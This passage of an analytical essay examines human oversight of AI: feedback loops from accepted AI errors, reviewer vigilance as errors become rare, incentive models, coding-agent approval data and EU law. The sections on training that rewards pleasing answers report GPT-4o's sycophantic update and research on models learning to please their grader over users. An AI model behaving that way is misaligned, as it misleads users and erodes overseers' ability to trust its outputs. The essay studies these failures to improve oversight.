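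This is encouraging for the mutual-learning argument, because both the experts and the model seem to have improved on a realistic task. But a better concept map doesn't show that an expert would classify new messages more accurately alone. The experts also did their own qualitative analysis of thousands of hackers' messages, which probably would have taught them something about hackers even without the model's feedback. To isolate the effect of that feedback, researchers would need other experts to study the same messages without it.

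*Human as a Knowledge Augmenter in Human–AI Interaction* (Cha, 2025) did include a comparison group. In the experiment, 127 doctors who were not radiology specialists labelled chest X-rays over four rounds. Some distinguished normal images from abnormal ones, and the others distinguished fluid in the lungs from pneumonia. In each round, a doctor studied seven images for 12 seconds each and then labelled 30 new ones. A small neural network then retrained on that doctor's labels, so each doctor in effect had their own model. One randomly chosen group saw the seven study images with their correct labels, and the other saw them without labels.

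The table shows how far ahead the group with labels was in the last round. The measure, Cohen's d, is Hedges' g without the correction for small samples.

| Task | Whose accuracy | Advantage (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or abnormal | Doctors | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.27 |
| Normal or abnormal | Models | 0.55 | 0.11 to 0.98 |
| Fluid or pneumonia | Doctors | 1.01 | 0.58 to 1.54 |
| Fluid or pneumonia | Models | 1.02 | 0.59 to 1.55 |

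There were no significant differences at the start. Less than six minutes of study with correct labels therefore improved the doctors' judgement, and their better labels produced better models. This is good evidence that a reviewer's skill is linked to the quality of the next model.

Cha's study provides less evidence about oversight because the doctors never saw the model's predictions, so they had no AI errors to catch. They learned from outcome feedback on images that the model had trained on. The model also picked the 30 new images at random, although Cha presents the method as a form of active learning. The test set had only 20 images, so one answer changed a score by 5 points.

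Cha repeated the experiment with neural networks in place of the doctors. The networks also learned, but the models trained on their labels hardly benefited. Cha concludes that the doctors' labels helped more because people can generalise from a few examples. But the networks were less accurate than the doctors, so their worse labels may be a simpler explanation.

Studies that follow changes in both people and AI are rare. Of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, 23 involved no adaptation by either side. Only the AI adapted in eight, only people adapted in 12, and both adapted in seven, including a study of reciprocal human-machine learning. Just 11 of the 50 looked beyond a single episode. Even studies of mutual adaptation don't necessarily measure what each side learned. For example, one of the seven concerns an AI mediator that revises a statement while group members change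 their positions. The reviewers chose works to cover the range of methods, so seven in 50 is not an estimate for the whole field, but it suggests that evidence is scarce.

Their review also mentions a risk to mutual learning. Repeated exposure to AI advice can erode the distinctive knowledge that made a person useful to the AI. A reviewer who has come to judge cases as the model does will supply labels that add little to what the model has already learned.

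### When the AI's own errors come back as labels

Training data approved by professionals still includes the errors they missed. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes the resulting loop, in which clinicians accept wrong recommendations and the algorithm relearns the same mistakes.

If a model gets 10% of cases wrong and reviewers accept 80% of those errors, then 8% of all labels repeat the model's mistakes and only 2% correct them. Some reviewers may well accept errors at that rate. In a mammography experiment that Sánchez describes, inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8% of images correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

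Missed errors distort testing as well as training. If the organisation tests the model against the approved answers, the errors that reviewers missed count as correct. The model will appear to be 98% accurate when it is 90% accurate, leaving aside any right answers that reviewers changed to wrong ones.

Repeated retraining makes the arithmetic of overrides more important. Let a again be the model's accuracy, c the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and w the share of its right answers that they wrongly overturn. If a new model reproduces the reviewed answers exactly, then

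new accuracy = a + c × (1 − a) − w × a

If a reviewer corrects a constant share c of errors and overturns a constant share w of right answers, accuracy settles at c / (c + w). For a reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and overturns 3% of right answers, that is 93%, which is also the level at which the reviewer stops improving the results.

| Accuracy at the start | After one retraining | After two | After three | Eventually |
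|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.6% | 88.8% | 90.6% | 93.0% |
| 99% | 96.4% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 93.0% |

The same corrections that improve the weak model would make the strong one worse. In reality, c and w change as the model does, and no model copies its labels perfectly. A model can also do better than its labels if their mistakes are random, because training tends to average those out. Mistakes that reviewers accepted are harder to average out because they follow the model's own pattern.

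Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, measured how much people improve on models of different quality. They had 1,408 people solve puzzles that involved choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. A computer can find the best possible set, so the researchers could score every solution as a share of that set's value. Some participants worked alone, while others saw a recommendation from one of six models.

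People who worked alone averaged 90.9%. With the weakest model, which scored 72% by itself, they averaged 89.4%, 17.4 points above the model. With the strongest, which scored 92%, they averaged 92.6%, a gain over the model that could be due to chance. Sühr and colleagues infer that a model that began anywhere between 72% and 92% would end up at about 92% if a company kept retraining it on people's answers.

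So corrections could raise a weak model slightly above the level of unaided people, but not much further. But nobody retrained a model this way, and the inference assumes that each new model would match people's answers perfectly. The participants were also solving puzzles with help, and people who only approve finished answers might improve on them less.

The screen showed the value of both the participant's solution and the model's, so people could have submitted whichever was higher. They often didn't, and if they had, the model would have settled above 92%. Paying people more for better solutions had no measurable effect when they worked without a model, and Sühr and colleagues didn't test different bonus sizes when people worked with a model.

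In medicine, accepting a model's error can change the patient's outcome as well as the record. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, consider a model that wrongly predicts that a patient will die. If doctors trust it and give comfort care instead of treatment, the patient may die, and the prediction will look correct in the record.

In a simulation using data from 31,269 intensive-care stays, false alarms that clinicians accepted became positive labels in the data used to update the model. When the simulated clinicians always trusted the model, false alarms became more common with repeated updates. A model trained on data up to 1997 and never updated did worse than one repeatedly updated with clean data, but better than one repeatedly updated with data containing the false labels.

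The damage progressed more slowly when clinicians trusted the model less often. Retraining on all past data was also safer than updating on only the most recent data. In one experiment, a standard measure of accuracy stayed flat while false alarms multiplied, so a hospital monitoring only that measure would have missed the problem. Adam and colleagues describe their simulation as a worst case because every accepted false alarm produced a false label.

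Leaving a model unchanged is not a general solution, because patients, diseases and treatments change. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes simulations of sepsis prediction during the COVID-19 pandemic in which retrained models did better than unchanged ones. A hospital therefore needs new data for retraining, even though its own AI may have contaminated that data.

Labels can mislead even when the AI is right and the clinicians respond well. Suppose a model correctly warns that a patient is likely to die, and doctors save the patient. The record then links the same warning signs to survival, and a new model may underestimate their danger. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with hospital data. When 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, retraining the model once lowered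 from 82% to 74% the chance that it would rank a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived.

The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as low-risk died because staff neglected them, so prevented deaths may not explain the whole drop. Vaid and colleagues tried leaving out patients whose care had changed because of a prediction, or marking them in the data. Neither method fully restored performance, and both require a record of which predictions staff acted on.

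The extreme case is a model trained only on AI output. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes language models trained on medical reports for five generations, each using only reports that the previous generation had written. The reports came to cover a narrower range of disease and became less reliable for diagnosis. Nobody corrected the reports, so the experiment shows the decline that human reviewers would need to prevent but doesn't test how well they can prevent it.

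Hospitals could reduce the contamination by tracking where their labels come from. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) proposes tagging records that AI has influenced and pausing retraining when their number passes a threshold. According to the paper, no known hospital does this in practice, and clinicians may see the tags as surveillance. Retraining stops needlessly if the threshold is too low, and errors still build up if it is too high.

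Adam and colleagues found that discarding every new case the model had flagged as positive worked nearly as well as removing exactly the false labels. Sühr and colleagues recommend having outside experts confirm diagnoses, or following up with patients to see whether the diagnosis was right. Both options cost more, but they also catch errors that the AI and the reviewer both made.

### When training rewards pleasing answers

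User ratings are easy to collect in large numbers, but people may rate an answer highly because they like it, whether or not it is good for them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

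One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably added to the increase in sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the ratings. It still considers them useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

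The tests before release failed in a similar way to a test with contaminated labels. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the model. The results were good, but a model that pleases people will do well on measures of whether people are pleased. OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

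Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the results from users were positive, and later described this decision as "the wrong call". Human feedback therefore contributed to the problem, though the only warning also came from people. The experts looked at the model's behaviour as a whole, whereas each user rated an answer they had just received.

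A model's pleasing answers may come from a more general tendency that researchers call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model does what it expects its grader to score highly, even when the user wants something else. This is rarely visible in normal use, because graders and users mostly want the same things.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) describe a way to distinguish a model that is trying to please its grader from one that is trying to do what users or developers want. If a model is trained on documents saying that its grader prefers a certain style of code and then starts using that style, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. The researchers therefore gave models information in which the grader wanted one thing and users or developers wanted another. They tested versions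 of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and the later versions followed the grader's preference more often.

This suggests that more training of this kind can strengthen the tendency to please whoever or whatever gives the score. The result comes from a single run, and safety-trained models may behave differently. If it holds more widely, reviewers who approve answers because they look right could train a model to produce answers that look right. Their approval rate would rise, and they might take that as a sign that their corrections were working.

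### Improvement without human corrections

A more basic objection is that AI systems no longer depend much on people correcting them case by case. A computer can run a program's tests or check each step of a formal proof, and use the result as a reward. Where it can't, another AI can rate the answers. A developer can grade millions of attempts this way, while a reviewer may supply a few dozen corrections a week.

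In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) take this further by having AI agents design the training. The agents proposed methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure in a model, including deception and sycophancy, while preserving most of its general ability. The best methods significantly reduced the failures on the public benchmarks used to measure progress, and the improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

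The agents did no better when they started from people's ideas, and the agents' best methods beat ideas from experienced researchers. For failures like these, a company would probably gain more from automated research than from asking reviewers to correct individual answers.

But people had already identified these failures and turned them into benchmarks. OpenAI's release tests in April 2025 included none for sycophancy, so the agents would have had no measure of it to optimise against. People still have to notice that something is wrong and define it well enough to test. Baig and colleagues' test with research proposals suggests that AI also still has difficulty choosing what to work on.

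Automatic grading doesn't remove the other problems either. A model can learn to produce what an automatic grader rewards, just as it can with a human grader. An AI judge may also share the errors of the model it rates, since Shi and colleagues found that two AI models' errors resembled each other more than a model's errors resembled people's.

The objection is therefore strongest where a computer can check the answer easily and reliably, because a reviewer's corrections then add little to what the developer can get without them. Corrections help more where checking takes judgement and the reviewer has knowledge the model lacks. In the physician's case, software could compare the dose in a draft with a dosing table, but no such table exists for deciding whether a worried patient should come in that day.

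## Whether reviewers stay attentive as AI errors become rare

Reviewers must keep reading an AI's work closely to supply judgement it lacks, but they have less reason to do so as the AI improves. Suppose an AI makes one error per 1,000 outputs and a reviewer reads 50 outputs a day. On average, the reviewer encounters one error every 20 working days, or about 12 a year. If errors occur at random, the wait is often longer, with a 14% chance of encountering none in 40 working days.

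### How rare errors weaken checking

Someone who approves all 1,000 outputs without reading them is right 999 times, and may go weeks before anything shows that they weren't reading.

When AI errors are rare, even reviewers who read everything will be wrong about most of the outputs they flag. If a reviewer flags 80% of wrong outputs and 2% of correct ones, about 82% of the flags are right when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, but only about 4% are right when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. A reviewer who finds that 24 out of 25 flags are mistaken will probably start letting doubtful outputs through.

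That is partly rational. In signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, an ideal reviewer rejects an output when

P(evidence if wrong) / P(evidence if right) > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed error)

If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, a reviewer is justified in flagging an output only when what they see is much more likely to come from a wrong output than from a right one. It must be more than 9 times as likely when the AI's error rate is 10%, and more than 999 times as likely when the rate is 0.1%. So even a reviewer whose attention never slips should catch a smaller share of errors as they become rarer. The threshold comes back down only if a missed error is far worse than a false alarm.

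Reviewers' attention does slip as errors become rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research on human monitoring, which found that people are less likely to detect a signal as signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. Rest may help a tired reviewer, but it won't help one who has correctly concluded that most suspicions are groundless.

Managers would have trouble noticing either problem. Even if someone later discovered all 12 of a year's errors, a reviewer who catches half of them on average would catch from three to nine in most years. One year's record is therefore weak evidence of whether a reviewer is getting better or worse.

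### How rare errors weaken learning

Reviewers who catch a third of the errors, as the physicians in Biro's test did, would have about four a year to learn from. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a simple model of the consequences, which it credits to Singh and colleagues. The smallest share of cases that a person must work through without decisive help from the AI, if their skill is not to decline, is

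h = γ / (φp + γ)

γ is the rate at which skill fades and φ the rate at which it grows when the person diagnoses an AI failure. As p falls, h rises towards 100%. A radiology department with a very good AI would have to let its radiologists read more than nine cases in ten without relying on it.

This result depends on people learning only from the AI's failures. *The Institutional Window* also considers a version in which checking a correct output teaches something, and finds that h still rises as the AI improves unless a correct output teaches exactly as much as a failure. That is true, but the size of the rise changes greatly. The table assumes, for illustration, that φ is ten times γ.

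| What checking a correct output teaches | h if AI is wrong 10% of the time | h if wrong 1% | h if wrong 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| A tenth as much as diagnosing an error | 34% | 48% | 50% |
| Half as much | 15% | 17% | 17% |

In the last row, the improvement in the AI hardly matters. So the more reviewers learn from confirming a right answer, the weaker the argument that rare errors leave them with too little practice. None of the experiments on learners measured how much people learn this way.

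### Radiologists and physicians who received wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate, on a standard scale, how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first 10 of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

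| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These large gaps combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, because nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion. For example, if the inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% right alone, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 40.

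According to Sánchez, ten British screening readers in an eye-tracking study examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the median share of cancers they detected fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also spent less time looking at these cancers. This form of automation bias is especially worrying because a missing alert gives reviewers nothing to check.

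Experience seems to help reviewers resist AI errors, though more in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without AI and only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both with and without AI. These percentages are rough because each comes from only 30 readings. If experience does protect reviewers, later generations may have less of that protection, as Bainbridge feared for plant operators.

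Knowing that AI makes mistakes isn't enough to keep people from being misled by them. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group saw ChatGPT's ordinary suggestions. The other saw suggestions with serious errors inserted in three of the cases, and scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

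*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial, tested more specific help for trained physicians. The 72 participants diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit may be smaller in practice, because Shi and colleagues found that models' natural errors tend to coincide. In this trial, researchers had inserted the errors, so there was no particular reason for the other models to share them.

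Sánchez mentions an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. So some of what looks like excessive trust in AI may be an ordinary response to advice from any source that seems competent.

All of these people were making diagnoses with AI help, and the AI was wrong in 30% of Dratsch's test cases and in half of the physicians' cases. People followed wrong advice even though it was common, but the results don't show what happens as it becomes rarer.

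### When the AI gets better or the session gets longer

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua compared the effects of better and worse AI on 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 job applications. A randomly selected group received an algorithm's recommendations. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's summary that recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. This is consistent with people relaxing as the AI improves. But the recruiters were taking advice rather than reviewing the AI's decisions, and the experiment covered only one task.

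*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the closest test of reviewers facing a rare error. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

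The fall from 17% to 5% fits the argument that people stop reading when nothing is ever wrong. However, most testers approved the command even at the start, so a long run of safe requests explains only a small part of the failure. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a deleted file would have done them no harm, and those who reached 50 requests may already have been the quickest to approve. Anthropic published the figures to support its decision to replace most of these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly.

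Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show inattention, because if only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which is more informative. People may scrutinise a plan because they have a view about what it should contain, while they find little to disagree with in a single command mid-task.

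### Why vigilance costs more as AI improves

Even reviewers who are capable of staying alert may decide that it isn't worth the effort. Hamsa Bastani, who worked on the Turkish school and chess experiments, and Gérard Cachon made this argument in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, restate and generalise the model, which makes roughly these assumptions:

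1. The AI is wrong with probability p, and the reviewer knows p.
2. The reviewer chooses how much effort to make. More effort catches a larger share of the errors but costs the reviewer more.
3. The employer can't see the effort, so pay depends only on whether the final outputs are right. Pay can't be less than zero.
4. The reviewer chooses whatever leaves the most pay after subtracting the cost of the effort.

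If the AI is wrong with probability p and the reviewer catches a share q of its errors, the final output is right with probability 1 − p(1 − q). The reviewer's effort therefore affects pay only in the small fraction of cases where the AI is wrong.

A simplified version shows why this is expensive. Suppose a careful check costs the reviewer effort worth $1 and catches every error, and the employer pays R dollars for each correct output. A reviewer who checks ends up with R − 1. A reviewer who approves everything gets R(1 − p) on average. Checking is worthwhile only if

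R ≥ 1 / p

The employer has to pay the reviewer $10 per output if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $100 if it is wrong 1% of the time, and $1,000 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Each check costs only $1, and the reviewer keeps the rest. The payment has to be this large because a reviewer who never checks would still collect almost all of it on average, and the small share lost by not checking has to be worth $1.

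Yin and colleagues prove that when pay is a linear function of the number of correct outputs, it must rise at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More elaborate schemes, such as a bonus for a perfect month, also require pay that grows without limit as p approaches zero, but the proven minimum grows much more slowly, in proportion to ln(1/p) for a reviewer who is indifferent to risk. As the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, ln(1/p) only triples, while 1/p rises a hundredfold. A more elaborate scheme might therefore cost far less than a linear one.

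According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational company might delay using better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged, rather than pay reviewers to stay attentive. Bastani and Cachon also find that an AI with predictable weaknesses is cheaper to oversee than one that is equally reliable at everything, since reviewers can focus on the cases where it is likely to fail.

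The conclusion depends mostly on the third assumption. If the employer could fine the reviewer a little over $1,000 for each missed error, checking would be worth the reviewer's time at an ordinary wage even when p is 0.1%. Few employees would accept such a contract, but a doctor who could lose their licence or be sued over a missed error is in a somewhat similar position.

The employer could also pay only for genuine AI errors that the reviewer catches. With p at 0.1%, a reward of $1,000 per catch would average about $1 per output. The proof does not cover such a reward, because the reward depends on the AI's answer having been wrong as well as on the final answer being right. However, someone would have to confirm every catch, and the reviewer would be paid only about once a month. Yin and colleagues' solution, planting errors that the employer knows about, would make the rewards more regular.

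The model also leaves out professional pride and concern for patients. According to Wharton's summary, professional norms alone won't sustain attention, but this is an assumption of the model rather than a result. The model does show that an employer who pays only for accurate results can't count on pay to keep reviewers careful.

### When less checking is reasonable

It is sometimes reasonable for reviewers to pay less attention as an AI improves. Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and reviewers who used to catch half of its errors now catch none. The errors that get through still fall from 50 to 10 per 1,000 outputs, and the reviewers have more time for other work. But if the error rate falls only from 2% to 1%, and reviewers become so much less attentive that they catch 20% of errors instead of 80%, the errors that get through double from 4 to 8 per 1,000.

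Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, connect this difference to how accurately people judge the AI. In their mathematical model, a worker with limited time decides how much effort to spend on each project. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a better AI always improves total output, because the worker cuts back on a project only to spend the time on something more valuable. If the worker overrates the AI, a better AI can reduce total output over some range. A worker who underrates it still benefits from improvements, but more slowly. So when reviewers check less, it matters whether their trust matches the AI's actual error rate.

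### What experienced users of a coding agent do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence that people change how they oversee AI without ceasing to oversee it. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action (the gate form of oversight). Users could instead turn on automatic approval and interrupt Claude Code when necessary (the switch form).

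| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. In the figures for automatic approval, new users had completed fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users about 750. In the figures for interruptions, new users had completed around 10.

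Experienced users interrupted the AI more often, whereas one would expect fewer interruptions if they had simply stopped paying attention. Anthropic concludes that they have switched from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It adds that they may have a better sense of when to intervene. If so, their oversight is better targeted, which would count against the view that people inevitably become passive as they get used to an AI.

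The same figures could also mean that users come to trust Claude more without getting better at choosing when to intervene. A user who approves each action can stop Claude by refusing one, but a user who has turned on automatic approval can only interrupt. Some of the increase in interruptions may therefore just replace refusals. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input, as Anthropic acknowledges. And people who found the tool untrustworthy probably left long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start.

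Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions and found that 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% applied equally to new and experienced users, interruptions to supply context or corrections would have risen from about 1.6% of turns among new users to 2.9% among experienced users.

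Other figures in the study give less support to the idea of closer monitoring. Anthropic's own staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 but 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less may be a sensible response to a better tool. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

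The usage data can't show whether oversight improved, because they don't record how often Claude was wrong or which errors users caught. Suppose Claude makes a serious mistake in 100 of 1,000 turns and an experienced user interrupts 90 turns. The user catches 80% of the mistakes if 80 of those interruptions stop one, but only 10% if 10 do. The usage data would look the same in both cases. To find out whether oversight improved, someone would have to grade a sample of turns, including ones that nobody interrupted, and compare the share of mistakes that new and experienced users caught.

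Smaller studies suggest that both kinds of user exist. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who used AI agents said they checked more carefully when the stakes were high and let low-stakes work through. But some also described staying active while checking only whether the agent had finished or the program ran. One said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in their checks but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic tests instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

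Software is also a favourable case for monitoring AI without approving each step, because a programmer can run code and compare versions before releasing anything. In much of medicine and law, checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it. Anthropic expects the shift away from step-by-step approval to be slower, or to look different, in such fields.

### What EU law asks of overseers

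Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risks and the setting. Overseers must be able to understand, override and stop a system, and to remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the article calls automation bias. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

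These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

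Awareness is a modest requirement, and the AI-literacy trial suggests that it won't be enough. The World Economic Forum article makes the related point that a law can guarantee a person the chance to intervene but not the ability to tell when to do so. A company could meet the requirement by training its reviewers and showing them on-screen warnings, without finding out how many errors they miss.

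Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But two inattentive reviewers can still miss most errors. Two people who each caught 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, would together catch about 25% if they worked independently, and fewer if they tended to overlook the same ones.

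## Ways of organising oversight that keep people and systems learning

Since a second inattentive reviewer adds little, many proposals try to change how each reviewer works. A change that improves the day's results may not improve the reviewer's skill or the AI. Researchers have tested outcome feedback, interfaces that make people think before accepting an answer, rationed AI help and warnings about an AI's weak points. Planted errors and regular work without AI are still mostly recommended rather than tested.

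### Prompt outcome feedback

People can learn quickly whether to trust an AI if someone tells them the right answer after each case. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about science and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model and answered again. The researchers chose which answer the model argued for, so that in the first four conversations it was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. They used the fifth to measure how much participants had come to trust it.

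One of the four experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, the kind of comparison that Berger and colleagues call for. Participants who got feedback followed a model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. For those without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%.

Feedback worked mainly by exposing bad advice. Trust started high and fell when people saw errors, so a reviewer of a nearly perfect AI would have few errors to learn from. The models also differed in accuracy as much as possible, whereas a working reviewer may have to tell an AI that is 98% accurate from one that is 95% accurate. In the first experiment, with 123 students, some had a model that was right half the time, and only one of four comparisons between it and the other two models was statistically significant.

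Jones and colleagues measured trust in the adviser, and their main results don't show whether anyone got better at the questions. Cha's experiment with chest X-rays is more encouraging, because a few minutes with correct labels improved both the doctors and the models trained on their answers.

The kind of feedback may matter too. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that, in an experiment, people who received AI recommendations without feedback did not, on average, learn over time. It suggests testing feedback about the truth, about the AI's accuracy, and about the person's own first answer alongside the AI's. For example, a hospital could tell a radiologist that they and the AI disagreed on 12 scans whose diagnoses are now certain, and that the AI was right about nine. That would be more useful than the AI's overall accuracy, because the radiologist has to choose between their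 own answer and the AI's when the two disagree.

According to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Lai and colleagues found that researchers provided feedback in only six of 124 studies of people making decisions with AI.

### When feedback cannot teach

Berger and colleagues draw on research that distinguishes "kind" settings, where feedback is prompt and accurate, from "wicked" ones, where it is noisy, late or missing.

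Few tasks offer better conditions for learning than chess. A player can see everything relevant on the board, have a program grade a move within a second, and repeat this thousands of times.

Radiologists who screen for cancer learn far more about their false alarms than about the cancers they miss. A radiologist who calls a woman back can usually find out within weeks whether she has cancer. A radiologist who clears her learns nothing more unless a cancer is found later. In the AI group of the MASAI trial, 1.55 women in every 1,000 had a cancer that appeared between screenings. At that rate, a radiologist who read 5,000 mammograms a year would have about eight such cases, spread over months or years, and would hear of them only if the clinic traced each one back to its reader. Even a traced case is ambiguous, because the tumour may have been too small to see at the time.

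A strategic judgement can be almost impossible to learn from. Suppose a company's directors review an AI's recommendation to enter a foreign market. The result takes years, depends partly on competitors and exchange rates, and doesn't show what would have happened if the company had stayed out. If good advice succeeded 60% of the time and bad advice 40%, the directors would need to see about 65 outcomes to have a 95% chance of telling which kind they were getting. At three decisions a year, that would take more than 20 years, and both the AI and the directors would have changed by then.

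When the correct answer arrives too late to be useful feedback, an organisation can use another reviewer's opinion instead. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), software checked clinicians' work during patient visits and showed a red alert when it suspected a mistake. Over time, clinicians who saw the alerts made fewer of the common mistakes that triggered them, even before any alert appeared. This is some of the best evidence that professionals can learn from feedback in ordinary work, although in this case the AI was reviewing the clinicians rather than the other way round.

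But the software also measured the improvement, so some clinicians may have learned to write notes that passed its checks. Human judges could not easily have settled this, because when two raters looked for errors, their agreement scores were only between 0.22 and 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. Among the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved, performance slipped back towards the end, and the researchers suspect that this group had stopped engaging with the tool.

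### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Recording an answer before seeing the AI's lets reviewers practise the task and gives them something to compare with the AI's output. This is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

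In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared ordinary explanations of AI advice with cognitive forcing designs, which made people answer first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask to see it. The forcing designs did more to stop people from accepting wrong suggestions, but people tended to find the most effective designs the most frustrating, which gives a company a reason to drop them.

Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They were least effective for people with a low need for cognition, meaning those who take little pleasure in demanding thought. Jones and colleagues found that people with a high need for cognition were the best at resisting a persuasive model. Forcing functions may therefore be least helpful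 for the reviewers who are most easily swayed.

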